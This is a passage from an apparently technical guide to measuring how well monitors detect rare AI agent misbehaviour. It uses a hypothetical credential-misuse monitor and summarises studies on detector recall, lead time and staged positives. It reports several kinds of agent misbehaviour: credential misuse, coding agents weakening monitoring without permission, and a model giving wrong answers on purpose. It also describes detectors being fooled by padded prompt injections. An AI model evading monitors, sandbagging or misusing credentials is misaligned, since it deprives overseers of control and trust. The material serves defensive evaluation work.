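| 10 | 0.066 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| 20 | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| 50 | 0.031 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 100 | 0.023 | 0.021 | 0.021 |

When negatives greatly outnumber positives, the standard error at this AUROC is close to 0.21/√m, where m is the number of positives. Quadrupling the positives therefore halves the error, while having a thousand times as many negatives hardly changes it. The credential monitor's 2,000 negatives are more than enough for any number of positives the developer is likely to find soon.

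When negatives are scarce, adding more reduces the number of positives a study needs. *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) calculates how many units a study needs for an 80% chance of showing that a detector with a true AUROC of 0.9 exceeds 0.85. If half the units are positive, the study needs 412, including 206 positives. With two negatives for every positive, it needs 464 units, but only about 155 positives.

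The formula is unreliable with very few positives. For five positives and an AUROC of 0.9, the interval of ±1.96 standard errors runs from 0.72 to 1.08, although AUROC cannot exceed 1. If all five outscore every negative, the formula gives a standard error of 0, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Pairing positives with negatives gives a safe lower limit. If each positive is paired with a different negative, the five pairs are independent, so the chance of ranking all of them correctly is at most *A*⁵, where *A* is the true AUROC. This chance is 5% when *A* is 0.55. Five perfectly ranked positives therefore show, at one-sided 95% confidence, only that the AUROC is at least 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected from random scoring.

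The approximation is worse when AUROC is high, even with more data. *Resolving power* (2023) compares intervals from the formula with simulated ones at an event rate of 1%. At an AUROC of 0.65 they nearly agree, with 0.591–0.709 from the formula and 0.596–0.702 from simulation. At 0.95 the formula gives 0.92–0.98 and the simulation 0.929–0.967, so the formula's interval is more than 50% too wide. That error is cautious, but evaluators cannot count on this. *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model* (2013) tested another common variance estimate and found it accurate except when a high AUROC, a small sample and many distinct score values occurred together, as they do for a promising new monitor with few positives.

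For planning, a cruder rule doesn't require guessing the AUROC. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) takes the standard error to be at most about 1/(2√N), where *N* is the size of the smaller class. This gives 0.041 for 150 positives, 0.079 for 40, and 0.22 for five. The paper uses the rule to exclude prediction tasks too small to test a model on, not as a confidence interval.

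All of these figures assume that the positives are independent. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, studied a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. When they covered part of the image with a black rectangle, the robot failed in 83 of 100 runs. They labelled up to 16 steps before each failure as positive, which could give some 1,300 positives, but neighbouring steps are nearly identical, so the error depends on at most 83 independent positives. They advise resampling whole runs to get an interval, but their own results are point estimates.

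Mahato and Ren's best monitor reached an AUROC of 0.972 on these steps, but it still raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per undisturbed run. They describe the 0.972 as retrospective because the test runs had the same tasks and starting positions as the runs used to build the monitor. In another condition, they altered the image's colours, and the robot failed in none of 100 runs. Without any failures, AUROC was undefined, and they could not test whether the monitor would recognise failures under that disturbance.

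### Lead time

Lead time has the smallest sample of the three measures, because it can be measured only for positives on which the detector raised an alarm. Suppose the evaluators later find ten real cases of credential misuse. The monitor raises an alarm on eight, with lead times of 40, 22, 15, 12, 8, 3, −1 and −6 minutes, and misses the other two. There are at least three ways to summarise these results.

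| Summary | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Median lead time of the eight detected cases | 10 minutes | −6 to 40 minutes |
| Median of all ten, ranking a miss below any late alarm | 5.5 minutes | no alarm to 22 minutes |
| Share of all ten with at least five minutes' warning | 50% | 19% to 81% |

The intervals for the medians require no assumption about how lead times are distributed. Each lead time has an even chance of being below the true median, so *n* of them all fall on the same side of it with probability 2 × (½)ⁿ. With five detected events, that probability is 6.25%, so the range from the shortest to the longest lead time contains the true median 93.75% of the time. With six, it does so 96.9% of the time, so a distribution-free 95% interval for the median needs at least six detected events. With eight, the interval is still the full range. With 30, it runs from the tenth-shortest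 to the 21st-shortest lead time, so a few extreme values no longer affect it.

The first row of the table looks best but can mislead readers the most, because its median covers only the detected cases. If the monitor had also missed the three cases with the shortest lead times, that median would have risen from 10 to 15 minutes, while recall would have fallen from 80% to 50%. Readers therefore need both figures.

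The third row is the most useful if the developer knows how long it takes to act on an alarm. If stopping an agent takes five minutes, a miss, a late alarm and a three-minute warning all count as failures because they leave too little time. The share is a proportion, so the exact binomial interval applies, and showing that it is at least 90% again takes 29 positives without a failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure for robots, counting a failure as detected only if the alarm comes at or before the moment the failure begins. Its procedure chooses a threshold to guarantee both a minimum early recall and a maximum false-alarm rate. In four to seven of 14 experiments, depending on the target, the procedure set no threshold because the data could not support both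 guarantees.

Evaluators should keep late alarms in the calculation with their negative lead times. Dropping the −1 and −6 would raise the median lead time of the detected cases from 10 to 13.5 minutes. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) gives late alarms a lead time of zero and counts a positive without an alarm as a miss. Scoring late alarms as zero leaves the median unchanged in this example but hides how late they were.

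Runs that end before the event are harder to classify. If the monitor raises an alarm at minute 12 and the run reaches its time limit at minute 60 without misuse, the run counts as a negative and the alarm as false, even though the agent might have misused a credential at minute 70. Howe, who predicts when models acquire an ability in training, distinguishes runs that would have acquired it with a larger budget from runs that never could. Evaluators of agents can seldom make this distinction, but they can fix the length of every run in advance, define the event as misuse within that time, and report how many alarms came shortly before the cut-off.

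If an alarm stops an agent that was about to misuse a credential, the reviewers find no event and count a successful warning as a false alarm. To measure lead time, the developer has to let the agent continue after the alarm, in an environment where misuse does no harm.

### Monitors with equal AUROC and unequal warning

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori et al., 2026) measured how much AUROC can miss about timing. Its protocol, PREWARN, sets a monitor's threshold to give a chosen false-alarm rate, then compares the monitor's first alarm with the labelled start of the failure. The paper applied PREWARN to repetition loops, in which a language model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. Three open models, Apertus, Llama and Mistral, each answered 3,630 prompts ten times, with at most 4,096 tokens (word fragments) per answer. Another language model labelled where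 each loop began, and people checked its labels for the test answers.

The main monitors were *probes*, which are activation monitors like those Gao audited. Here, they score every token. Training an adapted probe also involves retraining part of a copy of the model to make the signal easier to read. For comparison, a length rule raised an alarm only when an answer reached the length limit. The results below are for Apertus, with 116 looping answers and thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate.

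| Monitor | AUROC | Recall | Detected loops with an alarm before the start | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length rule | 0.9990 | 100% | 0% | −3,276 tokens |
| Repeated-phrase rule | 0.9972 | 99% | 13.9% | −187 tokens |
| Probe | 0.9994 | 100% | 65.8% | 172 tokens |
| Adapted probe | 0.9991 | 100% | 69.5% | 214 tokens |

The length rule has an almost perfect AUROC because looping answers always reach the length limit and most others do not. It can never warn of a loop, since the answer is already finished when it raises an alarm. AUROC does not reflect this because it is calculated from the highest score anywhere in each answer, so a high score deep inside the loop counts as much as one before it.

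AUROC was also a poor way to choose among the probes. De Negri and colleagues ranked 27 probes by validation AUROC and by the share of the last 256 tokens before a loop that each probe flagged in the test. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.33, where 1 means identical order. Ranking the probes by the same share on validation data gave a correlation of 0.94 with the test ranking.

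The paper gives the probe's timing result as 65.8% ± 1.3 percentage points, but the ± 1.3 is only the spread over three training runs. With 116 loops, the sampling error is about ± 9 points even if the answers are independent, and answers to the same prompt may not be. The gap of almost 66 points between the probe and the length rule is far too large to be chance, but the four-point gap between the two probes is much less certain.

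Lead time also depends on where labellers place the start of the event. On Apertus, reviewers moved the start in 26% of the looping answers they checked. In ten of 139, the automatic label had been 380 to 1,250 tokens too late, which is more than the probe's median lead time. When a label is late, an alarm raised after the loop began can be miscounted as an early warning. The evaluators of the credential monitor should therefore decide in advance whether misuse begins when the agent copies a credential, types it or logs in.

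On Mistral, 26% of the probe's first alarms came before the loop, compared with 59% on Llama, and the median alarm was 108 tokens late. On prompts from two sources that the probes had not seen in training, the share of early alarms fell to 12% for Mistral and 20% for Llama, although the probes still detected almost every loop. Experiments on repetition cannot show whether similar signals precede misbehaviour such as credential misuse.

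### Howe's forecasts and the word "certified"

Howe's study is a useful test of these rules because he reports lead time, false alarms and recall together. He trained small language models on an artificial language and tried to predict when each would learn to continue a sequence it had seen earlier in the text, an ability that appears abruptly. A simpler component, which attends to the previous token, forms first, and he raised an alarm when its strength passed a fixed threshold.

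In 30 training runs that differed only in their random starting point, the ability appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. The alarm came first in all 30, with a median lead of 975 steps and a range of 825 to 1,125. Howe compared it with a rule based on the training loss, the model's average prediction error, whose threshold was chosen with hindsight. Both rules ranked the runs almost perfectly by when the ability would appear, with a correlation of 0.977. But the loss rule's median lead was only 50 steps, and at worst it was 25 steps late. The length rule in PREWARN also had a nearly perfect ranking but gave almost no warning.

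The detector raised an alarm on all 30 positives, which supports a recall of at least 90% for this setup. The lead time transfers less well to other setups. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model, the lead time grew to 2.27 times its former length. He therefore proposes a proportional rule, based on 80 runs in which the median alarm came 84% of the way to the event.

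To measure the false-alarm rate, Howe built models that could not acquire the ability, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. He reports no alarms on 33 such negatives and calls the rate "certified". If the 33 runs are independent, the one-sided 95% upper bound on that rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/33), or 8.7%. Howe's own limit for a usable forecaster was 5%, and showing that the rate is within it at the same confidence would take 59 negatives with no alarms.

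Pooling the 33 runs also hides a difference between rules. The original rule raised no alarms on ten models trained without repetition. Howe then designed a second language in which the early component is useful for another reason, and the same rule raised alarms on all ten models that could not acquire the ability. He had predicted this failure. His repaired rule requires a second signal at the same time. It raised no alarms on those ten models, but with so few models the upper bound on its false-alarm rate is still 26%.

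Howe also issued intervals for when the ability would appear, designed to be right 90% of the time. In one blind test, nine of ten were right, which he calls exactly the intended rate. But the exact 95% confidence interval for that success rate is 55% to 99.7%, so ten runs are too few to show whether his intervals were well calibrated. The result does make a complete failure of the method unlikely.

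### How many runs it takes to find the positives

The expected number of positives is the number of units times the event rate. To collect *k* positives at an event rate of *p*, a developer therefore needs k/p units on average.

| Event rate | 6 positives | 29 positives | 59 positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6,000 | 29,000 | 59,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 60,000 | 290,000 | 590,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 600,000 | 2.9 million | 5.9 million |

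The first column gives the minimum for a lead-time interval, assuming the detector catches every positive. At 50% recall, detecting six events requires twelve positives on average, and twice as many runs.

If agents misuse credentials in one run in 10,000, a test of 290,000 runs will contain 29 cases on average, but it has only slightly more than an even chance of containing at least 29. For a 95% chance, the developer would need about 384,000 runs. The developer may instead continue testing until the 29th case, as long as the decision to stop does not depend on which cases the monitor caught.

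At 10,000 runs a day, the agents would complete 290,000 in a month. Reading them all at ten minutes a run would take about 48,000 hours, or 24 people working for a year. Reading only the runs with alarms would be faster, but recall would appear to be 100% because any positives the detector missed would go unread.

The developer does not know the event rate, but the first 2,000 clean runs put its 95% upper bound at about 0.15%. At that rate, finding 29 positives would take about 19,400 runs on average. A lower rate would require more runs, and no number would be enough if agents never misuse credentials. For other events, known rates can help with planning. Williams and colleagues measured 4.6 flagged turns per 100,000 for extremist content, so finding 29 at that rate would take about 630,000 turns.

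A developer who cannot wait that long or read that much has to stage the events, which can produce the 29 positives in days.

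## Obtaining positives and limiting what they prove

When waiting for positives is too slow, evaluators can obtain them in six ways, one of which is staging the events. Each way yields a different kind of positive, so the measured recall may differ from the recall on *natural events* (those that occur by themselves), which is what evaluators want to know.

| Source of positives | Main cost | Recall it estimates | Assumption that carries it to natural events |
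|---|---|---|---|
| Larger random sample | reading every run | natural recall | later runs resemble the sampled ones |
| Targeted search with known weights | a search method, and reading some of the runs it skips | natural recall | reviewers had a known, non-zero chance of reading every run |
| Past incidents | little, if the records survive | recall on events somebody noticed | the detector catches unnoticed events as often |
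| Constructed positives | building scenarios | recall on staged, planted or induced events | the detector catches natural events as often |
| Milder or precursor events | defining and labelling a second event | recall on the milder event | the detector catches the serious event as often |
| Models altered to make the event common | retraining, and access to the model | recall on the altered model's events | the alteration leaves the event equally easy to catch |

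Collecting a larger sample requires the weakest assumption but the most reading. Evaluators who can't read enough runs have to choose more carefully which ones to read, or accept a different kind of positive.

### Searching with known weights

Suppose the developer has 100,000 unread runs. A text search finds 2,000 in which the agent opened a file of credentials. Reviewers read all 2,000 and find 12 misuses, of which the monitor caught 10. They also read 2,000 runs drawn at random from the other 98,000 and find one misuse, which the monitor missed.

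Each run in the random part stands for 49 runs, so the estimated number of misuses is 12 + 49 = 61, and the estimated recall is 10/61, or 16%. Without the weights, the recall estimate would be 10/13, or 77%. A random sample of 4,000 runs would have contained only two or three misuses on average.

The 16% is very uncertain. If the monitor had caught that one heavily weighted misuse, the estimate would be 59/61, or 97%. Even if reviewers had found no misuse in the random part, up to 0.15% of the 98,000 runs, or 147, could still contain one, and recall could be as low as 10/159, or 6%. Reviewers who skip the 98,000 runs learn only how well the monitor catches misuses that the text search can find.

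A finer version sorts units into bins by a classifier's score and draws a random sample from each bin. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this for online platforms that must report how much forbidden content they miss. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because people still label the samples. In a simulation from *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), sampling 60 items from each of ten bins cut the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014. The gain would be much smaller for a detector that gives most events a low score, since the misses would be scattered through the largest bins.

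### Incidents, milder events and altered models

Past incidents are real events and take little work to collect. Anthropic, for example, tested its classifier on 52 real dangerous actions. But an incident is recorded only if somebody noticed it, and if the monitor's own alarm led to the discovery, the monitor could not have missed it. Suppose a developer has ten recorded incidents, six of which were discovered through the monitor's alarms. If the monitor also flagged two of the four that people found independently, the evaluators should report a recall of 2/4, not 8/10.

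Milder events are often common enough to collect quickly. *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In the public part of the data, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of what the post calls monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens review or monitoring without the user's permission. At that rate, 1,500 sessions would contain about 29 positives.

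A language model labelled these sessions, and a second model challenged every case the first had marked as severe. This removes false positives but does not recover cases that the first model overlooked. A monitor built on a similar model might overlook the same cases, and its measured recall would then be too high. Even with perfect labels, the result would not apply directly to credential misuse, because serious misbehaviour may leave more traces than the milder kind, or the agent may hide it more carefully.

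A developer can also retrain a copy of the model so that it misbehaves often. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses models trained to misbehave only when a trigger phrase appears. Such a model may be carrying out a conditioned response rather than deceiving people to pursue a goal, and a detector that catches one kind of behavior might miss the other. Retraining is also a problem for activation monitors because it changes the internal state they read.

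### When constructed and natural recall are equal

The evaluators of the credential monitor decide to construct positives. If an engineer can build one scenario a day, 29 scenarios take about six working weeks. Finding 29 natural misuses at a rate of one in 10,000 would take 24 people a year of reading. The evaluators start with eight runs in which an agent uses a credential nobody gave it, and apply the monitor at its existing threshold. It catches seven, a recall of 87.5% with an exact interval of 47% to 99.7%.

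That interval describes constructed misuse. It describes natural misuse as well only if

P(alarm | constructed event) = P(alarm | natural event)

where each side is the probability of an alarm, given an event of that kind. The developer has no natural misuses from which to estimate the right-hand side, so the equality is an assumption that the eight runs cannot test.

Recall on staged misuses can differ from recall on natural ones because a staged misuse is easier to spot than a natural one of the same type, for instance if the evaluators named the file "admin passwords". It can also differ because the mix of types is different. Suppose the monitor catches 95% of misuses in which the agent types a password and 40% of those in which it uses a login that another program left open. If the evaluators stage equal numbers of each, they measure a recall of 67.5%. But if open logins make up 90% of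 natural misuses, natural recall is 45.5%.

The result is even weaker if the eight runs came from only two scenarios, because runs of the same scenario, like repeats of one task, are not independent. Suppose the agent finds a password in a configuration file in four runs and a colleague's access token in a chat log in the other four. If the monitor catches all four password runs and three token runs, recall is still 87.5%.

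| Correlation between runs of one scenario | Independent positives, roughly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 2 |

If the runs count as two positives, both caught, the exact interval for the detection rate is 16% to 100%. Another hundred repeats would measure more precisely how the monitor handles these two scenarios, but not how it would handle a third. With eight runs, it is more useful to test eight scenarios once each than to repeat two.

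Evaluators can tempt an agent into misuse instead of scripting it. This produces more natural behaviour, but they cannot fix the number of positives in advance because the agent may decline. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) advises caution about a monitor's recall on GPT-5.4 in tests for scheming because it is based on relatively few positives.

### Natural events unlike any constructed one

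Some natural events will resemble none of the constructed ones. Let *c* be the share of natural events that the constructed kinds cover. Then

natural recall = c × recall on covered kinds + (1 − c) × recall on uncovered kinds

Recall on the uncovered kinds of event could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, which sets a lower and an upper limit for recall on all natural events. If recall is 90% on the covered kinds and 30% of natural events are of uncovered kinds, overall recall is between 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% and 63% + 30% = 93%.

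| Share of natural events uncovered | Natural recall, if recall on covered kinds is 90% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 10% | 81% to 91% |
| 30% | 63% to 93% |
| 50% | 45% to 95% |

The range is exactly as wide as the uncovered share, and more constructed events of the same kinds do not narrow it. Sampling error adds to this width. With seven out of eight constructed events caught and 30% of natural events uncovered, the limits are about 33% and 99.8%. Even if an evaluator knew that recall on the covered kinds was exactly 90%, they could claim a natural recall of at least 80% only by arguing that no more than 11% of natural events are uncovered. That share cannot be estimated from test data without natural events, so the argument has to come from incident records, knowledge of the agent's tools, or people who try to think of new ways to misuse a credential.

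Allowing for a recall of zero on uncovered kinds of event is reasonable because detectors do fail on whole kinds. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built about 6,200 transcripts covering two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that look innocent. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUROC of 0.95 on decomposition attacks and 0.99 on injections. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation reached only 0.52 on injections, barely better than random scores. An evaluator who had constructed only decomposition attacks would have missed this failure. Pramod and colleagues expect results on their own benchmark to overstate real safety, because attackers can invent methods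 that no list contains.

Training has the same difficulty. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) reports that monitors fine-tuned to detect misbehaviour failed systematically to generalise.

### Reweighting to a rare event rate

Adding eight constructed positives to the 2,000 negatives lets evaluators compute every measure in the confusion table. Precision in the combined set is 7/(7 + 14), or 33%, but this figure depends on how many positives the evaluators chose to build. To get the precision reviewers would see, evaluators have to put recall, the false-alarm rate and a realistic event rate into the precision formula. At one misuse in 10,000 runs, 87.5% recall and a 0.7% false-alarm rate give a precision of 1.2%, or about 80 false alarms for each correct detection.

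Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, applied this correction to detectors of agents hijacked by prompt injection. They first examined eleven published evaluations. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. They then tested several detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent trajectories, using a test set of 831 hijacked trajectories and 825 negatives. The table compares precision at that ratio, calculated from the published rates, with precision when 2% of sessions are hijacked.

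| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision in the test set | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool counts and behaviour | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | about 80% | 7.6% |
| Sequence of tools | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | about 94% | 23.8% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | about 79% | 7.3% |
| Words in the full text | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% | 100% (at least 77%) |

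AlignmentCheck is a published prompt that asks a language model whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. The other detectors learned from AgentDrift's training data.

Precision depended on the choice of negatives as well as on the event rate. The detector that used tool counts and behaviour raised alarms on 38.7% of AgentDrift's hard negatives, compared with 11.8% of its ordinary harmless trajectories. At a 2% attack rate, the detector's precision would be 11.7% if all negatives were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard. The 7.6% in the table applies to AgentDrift's mixture, in which 27% of the negatives are hard.

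The formula assumes that the score distributions of positives and negatives stay the same when the event rate changes. An alternative that makes the same assumption is to discard positives until they are as rare as in use. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) did this in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* for programs that look for early cancer in images of the oesophagus. Their test set had 3,232 images with cancerous changes and 23,176 without. They repeatedly drew about 232 of the positives, one for every 100 negatives. Most of the eleven programs had low precision, although several separated positives from negatives well.

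Discarding positives wastes information. When Abbasi and colleagues discarded some of their positives in an earlier version of their study, the 95% interval for one measure was 2.46 times as wide as with weights.

Neither correction helps if the positives are unrepresentative. Abbasi and colleagues applied detectors trained on AgentDrift to recorded runs from AgentDojo. None ranked hijacked runs above harmless ones better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52. The word-based detector's AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.520. When they retrained it on AgentDojo, it reached 0.996, so the words in that benchmark can separate the two groups.

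The explanation is how people and programs built the data. In AgentDrift, the word "2026" appeared in 74% of harmless training trajectories and 5% of hijacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of hijacked runs and in no harmless run. A detector can therefore score almost perfectly by recognising wording that comes from how the data was generated.

The evaluators of the credential monitor run the same risk if all their positives are constructed and all their negatives are natural. They can reduce it by building a matching negative for each positive, with the same task and the same exposed credential but no misuse. Pramod and colleagues built 1,644 similar negatives, each identical to a harmful transcript until a message in which the agent refuses.

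AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either benchmark, did transfer, with an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo. Its own decision rule still raised alarms on 17.3% of harmless runs there, so its precision at a 2% attack rate would be 9.6%. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 in place of Llama, the figure was 32% on AgentDojo but 5.4% on AgentDrift. Abbasi and colleagues warn that Meta, which released the prompt, had evaluated it on AgentDojo and may have refined it with that benchmark in mind. They also had early results before they settled most of their analysis plans, though not the plan for AlignmentCheck. The transfer failures are too large for this to explain, but they come from one pair of benchmarks, tested in one direction.

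### Estimating how often very rare behaviour occurs

Some methods reach events far rarer than any test set would contain. What they estimate is an event rate, not a detector's recall.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, take a fixed prompt and ask how likely a language model is to produce an output with a given property. They adjust a copy of the model until it produces such outputs often, sample from the copy, and correct for the adjustment by giving each output the weight

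probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

Suppose an output has a probability of 1 in 100 million under the original model and 1 in 100 under the altered one. It appears about ten times in 1,000 samples from the altered model, and each appearance counts as a millionth of an event. The estimated rate is 10 × 0.000001 / 1,000, or 1 in 100 million. Producing that output once with the original model would take 100 million samples on average.

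Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish by other means, some as low as one in a billion. The method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the computation for the adjustment, for events defined by the presence of particular tokens and with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion. The estimates are still rough. For events rarer than one in ten million, with 128 samples per estimate on the small model GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16.

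The larger of the study's two models, Gemma-2, has only about 2.6 billion parameters. Nobody can yet independently check such estimates for an agent that works for hours. If the altered copy never produces some form of the event, the estimate will usually be too low. The same weights could in principle be used to estimate a detector's recall on the fixed prompt, by dividing the total weight of the events that raised an alarm by the total weight of all events, but the study estimates only how often events occur.

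*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event through a series of more common ones. If each of five stages has a 1 in 10 chance once the previous stage has occurred, the last has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and a moderate sample can measure each step. To estimate how often users get a model to break its rules, the paper multiplies how often a score passes a cut-off by the score's precision divided by its recall, both measured on labelled examples from the target population. A developer without positives cannot use this calculation to find recall, because it needs recall as an input.

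When an agent has never completed a dangerous task, evaluators can divide the task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state before each one. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out what follows if every such attempt fails in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*. In one example, an agent fails ten times at each of four milestones, and the evaluators want to show with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%.

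The 40 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 8.8% at every milestone, because the probability of 40 straight failures at that rate is 0.912⁴⁰, or about 2.5%. At the same rate, the probability of four successes in a row is 0.088⁴, or about 6 in 100,000. If any failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row to complete the task. In 169 attempts, each at one milestone, there are 166 places where such a streak could end, so the chance of completing the task is at most 166 × 0.00006, or 1%. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and the same test results support the 1% limit for no more than ten attempts.

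The result also requires that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and say that the test does not check it. It would fail if successes at successive milestones were positively correlated. Suppose that in 5% of campaigns the agent finds a flaw that makes every attempt succeed. Each of two milestones then has a success rate of 5%, but the agent completes both in 5% of campaigns rather than the 0.25% implied by independence. Since no attempt succeeded, there is still no completed task on which to measure a monitor's recall.

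### Whether constructed events are too easy

Constructed events may be easier to detect than natural ones, especially if the agent recognises them as tests. Smith and colleagues examined MASK, a public set of prompts that pressure models to lie. In one, the model plays a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When asked who had most likely written such prompts, it very often named people who research or build AI, but it seldom did so for prompts from real users. The question itself may have made the model suspicious, so these answers do not prove that it was suspicious while playing the part.

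A model may misbehave more openly when it treats a scenario as fiction or an exercise. Smith and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B that a correct answer to a virology question would help the user make a biological weapon. The model often gave a wrong answer and then explained that it had done so on purpose. A monitor could detect the deliberate error from the explanation alone.

For deception, it may also be unclear whether the event happened, since the label depends on what the model believed and intended. Credential misuse is easier to label, because whether an agent logged in with somebody else's password doesn't depend on what it believed. The agent may still hide natural misuse better than staged misuse.

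These objections are reasons not to read 87.5% as natural recall, but constructed positives still have other uses. If natural events are at least as hard to catch as constructed ones, recall on constructed events is an upper limit on natural recall. A monitor that caught two of eight staged misuses would have an exact interval of 3% to 65%, and its developer could conclude that natural recall is probably no higher than 65%.

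Constructed events can also expose a specific weakness. Abbasi and colleagues found that their simple detectors relied on the length of the text that tools returned, so they added 1,200 characters to the text carrying the attacker's instruction. Recall fell from 77.1% to 3.3% for the detector based on tool counts and behaviour, and from 68.2% to zero for the one based on tool sequences. They did not test whether the longer injections would still have hijacked an agent, but a developer would want to fix either detector even without that result.

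Another use is choosing between detectors. Engineers who look for faults in images often have no faulty examples. *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data* (2023) proposes making synthetic ones by altering normal images, then picking the detector that best separates them from unaltered images. Suppose a second credential monitor catches two of the eight staged misuses, both among the seven that the first monitor catches. The monitors disagree on five runs, and the first is right on all five. If they were equally good on such runs, a split this one-sided in either direction would have a probability of only 1 in 16. If the second monitor had caught six, the difference would be too small to justify preferring the first.

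Constructed events that are too easy to detect can still rank detectors correctly, as long as they are easier by a similar amount for every detector. *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2025), which studies faults in the interior sounds of electric cars, cautions that synthetic faults may be misleading when real faults differ greatly from them.

Abbasi and colleagues observed such a reversal. When the test contained only familiar tools, a detector that combined tool counts with behaviour had an AUROC of 0.879, and one that used behaviour alone had 0.830. When the researchers hid the tools' names, the combined detector's AUROC fell to 0.787 while the other's stayed at 0.830. The order changed when roughly half of the tool calls involved unfamiliar tools. The credential monitor's evaluators should therefore build their scenarios with the tools that agents will have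 in deployment, and repeat the comparison when those tools change.

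## Writing the result

A report on the credential monitor has to cover a false-alarm rate, an upper bound on the event rate and three measures that are undefined. It should state the number of positives before any percentage, because that number determines which percentages are meaningful.

### The report on 2,000 runs

Suppose the monitor in the example is a language model that works from a written description of credential misuse, so it needed no training data. Suppose also that the developer set its threshold on 500 earlier runs to keep false alarms to at most 2% of runs.

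| Entry | Credential monitor |
|---|---|
| Event and unit | An agent uses a credential nobody gave it. The event starts at first use. The unit is one run, and every run is a different task. |
| Fitting data | None |
| Calibration data | 0 positives, 500 negatives |
| Test data | 0 positives, 2,000 negatives, no exclusions |
| Labels | Reviewers read every test run in full without seeing its score. Nobody measured how many misuses they overlook. |
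| Threshold | 0.6. The developer fixed it on 1 June, and reviewers began labelling the test runs on 8 June. |
| False-alarm rate | 14/2,000 = 0.7% (95% interval 0.38% to 1.17%) |
| Event rate | 0/2,000, at most 0.15% (one-sided 95% bound) |
| AUROC | not estimable: 0 positives |
| Recall | not estimable: 0 positives |
| Lead time | not estimable: 0 positives |
| Constructed positives | none tested |
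| Assumptions | Runs are independent, reviewers recognise every misuse, and the agent and its tasks in use resemble those in the test. |
| Verdict | The false-alarm load is known. The ability to catch misuse is unknown. |
| What would change it | Staged or natural misuses would give a recall. A new agent version or new tools would require a new event-rate bound. |

"Not estimable: 0 positives" is better than a blank, a dash or "n/a". A reader may take a blank for an oversight and "n/a" for "not applicable", although recall does apply to this monitor. A zero would look like a measured failure. Gao's results table has dashes where he abstained from setting a threshold, and a note explaining that they are not observed zeros.

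Many decision-makers will read only a summary, so its first sentence should contain the fact they are most likely to get wrong:

> Reviewers found no misuse of credentials in 2,000 test runs, so the test could not show whether the monitor would catch it. The monitor raised false alarms on 0.7% of runs. At 10,000 runs a day, that means about 70 false alarms and 12 hours of review each day. If real use resembles the test, at most about 15 runs a day contain misuse (95% confidence), and the monitor might miss all of them.

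### The report with eight staged misuses

The evaluators then test the monitor on eight staged misuses, each from a different scenario. They leave the entries for natural events unchanged and report the new results in separate rows. If they merged the two sets, the table would include an AUROC and a precision, but readers couldn't tell from it that engineers had staged every positive.

| New or changed entry | Credential monitor |
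|---|---|
| Test data | Natural: 0 positives, 2,000 negatives. Constructed: 8 positives, 0 negatives. |
| Labels for constructed runs | Engineers scripted the misuse, and login records confirm that it happened. |
| AUROC, recall and lead time, natural events | not estimable: 0 positives |
| Recall, constructed events | 7/8 (95% interval 47% to 99.7%) |
| The missed run | The agent used a login that another program had left open. |
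| AUROC, constructed events against natural negatives | withheld: 8 positives, minimum 20 |
| Lead time, constructed events | not reported: the script sets the time between the first sign and the misuse |
| Added assumption | None for the constructed result. Applying it to real use assumes that the monitor catches natural misuse as often as staged misuse. |
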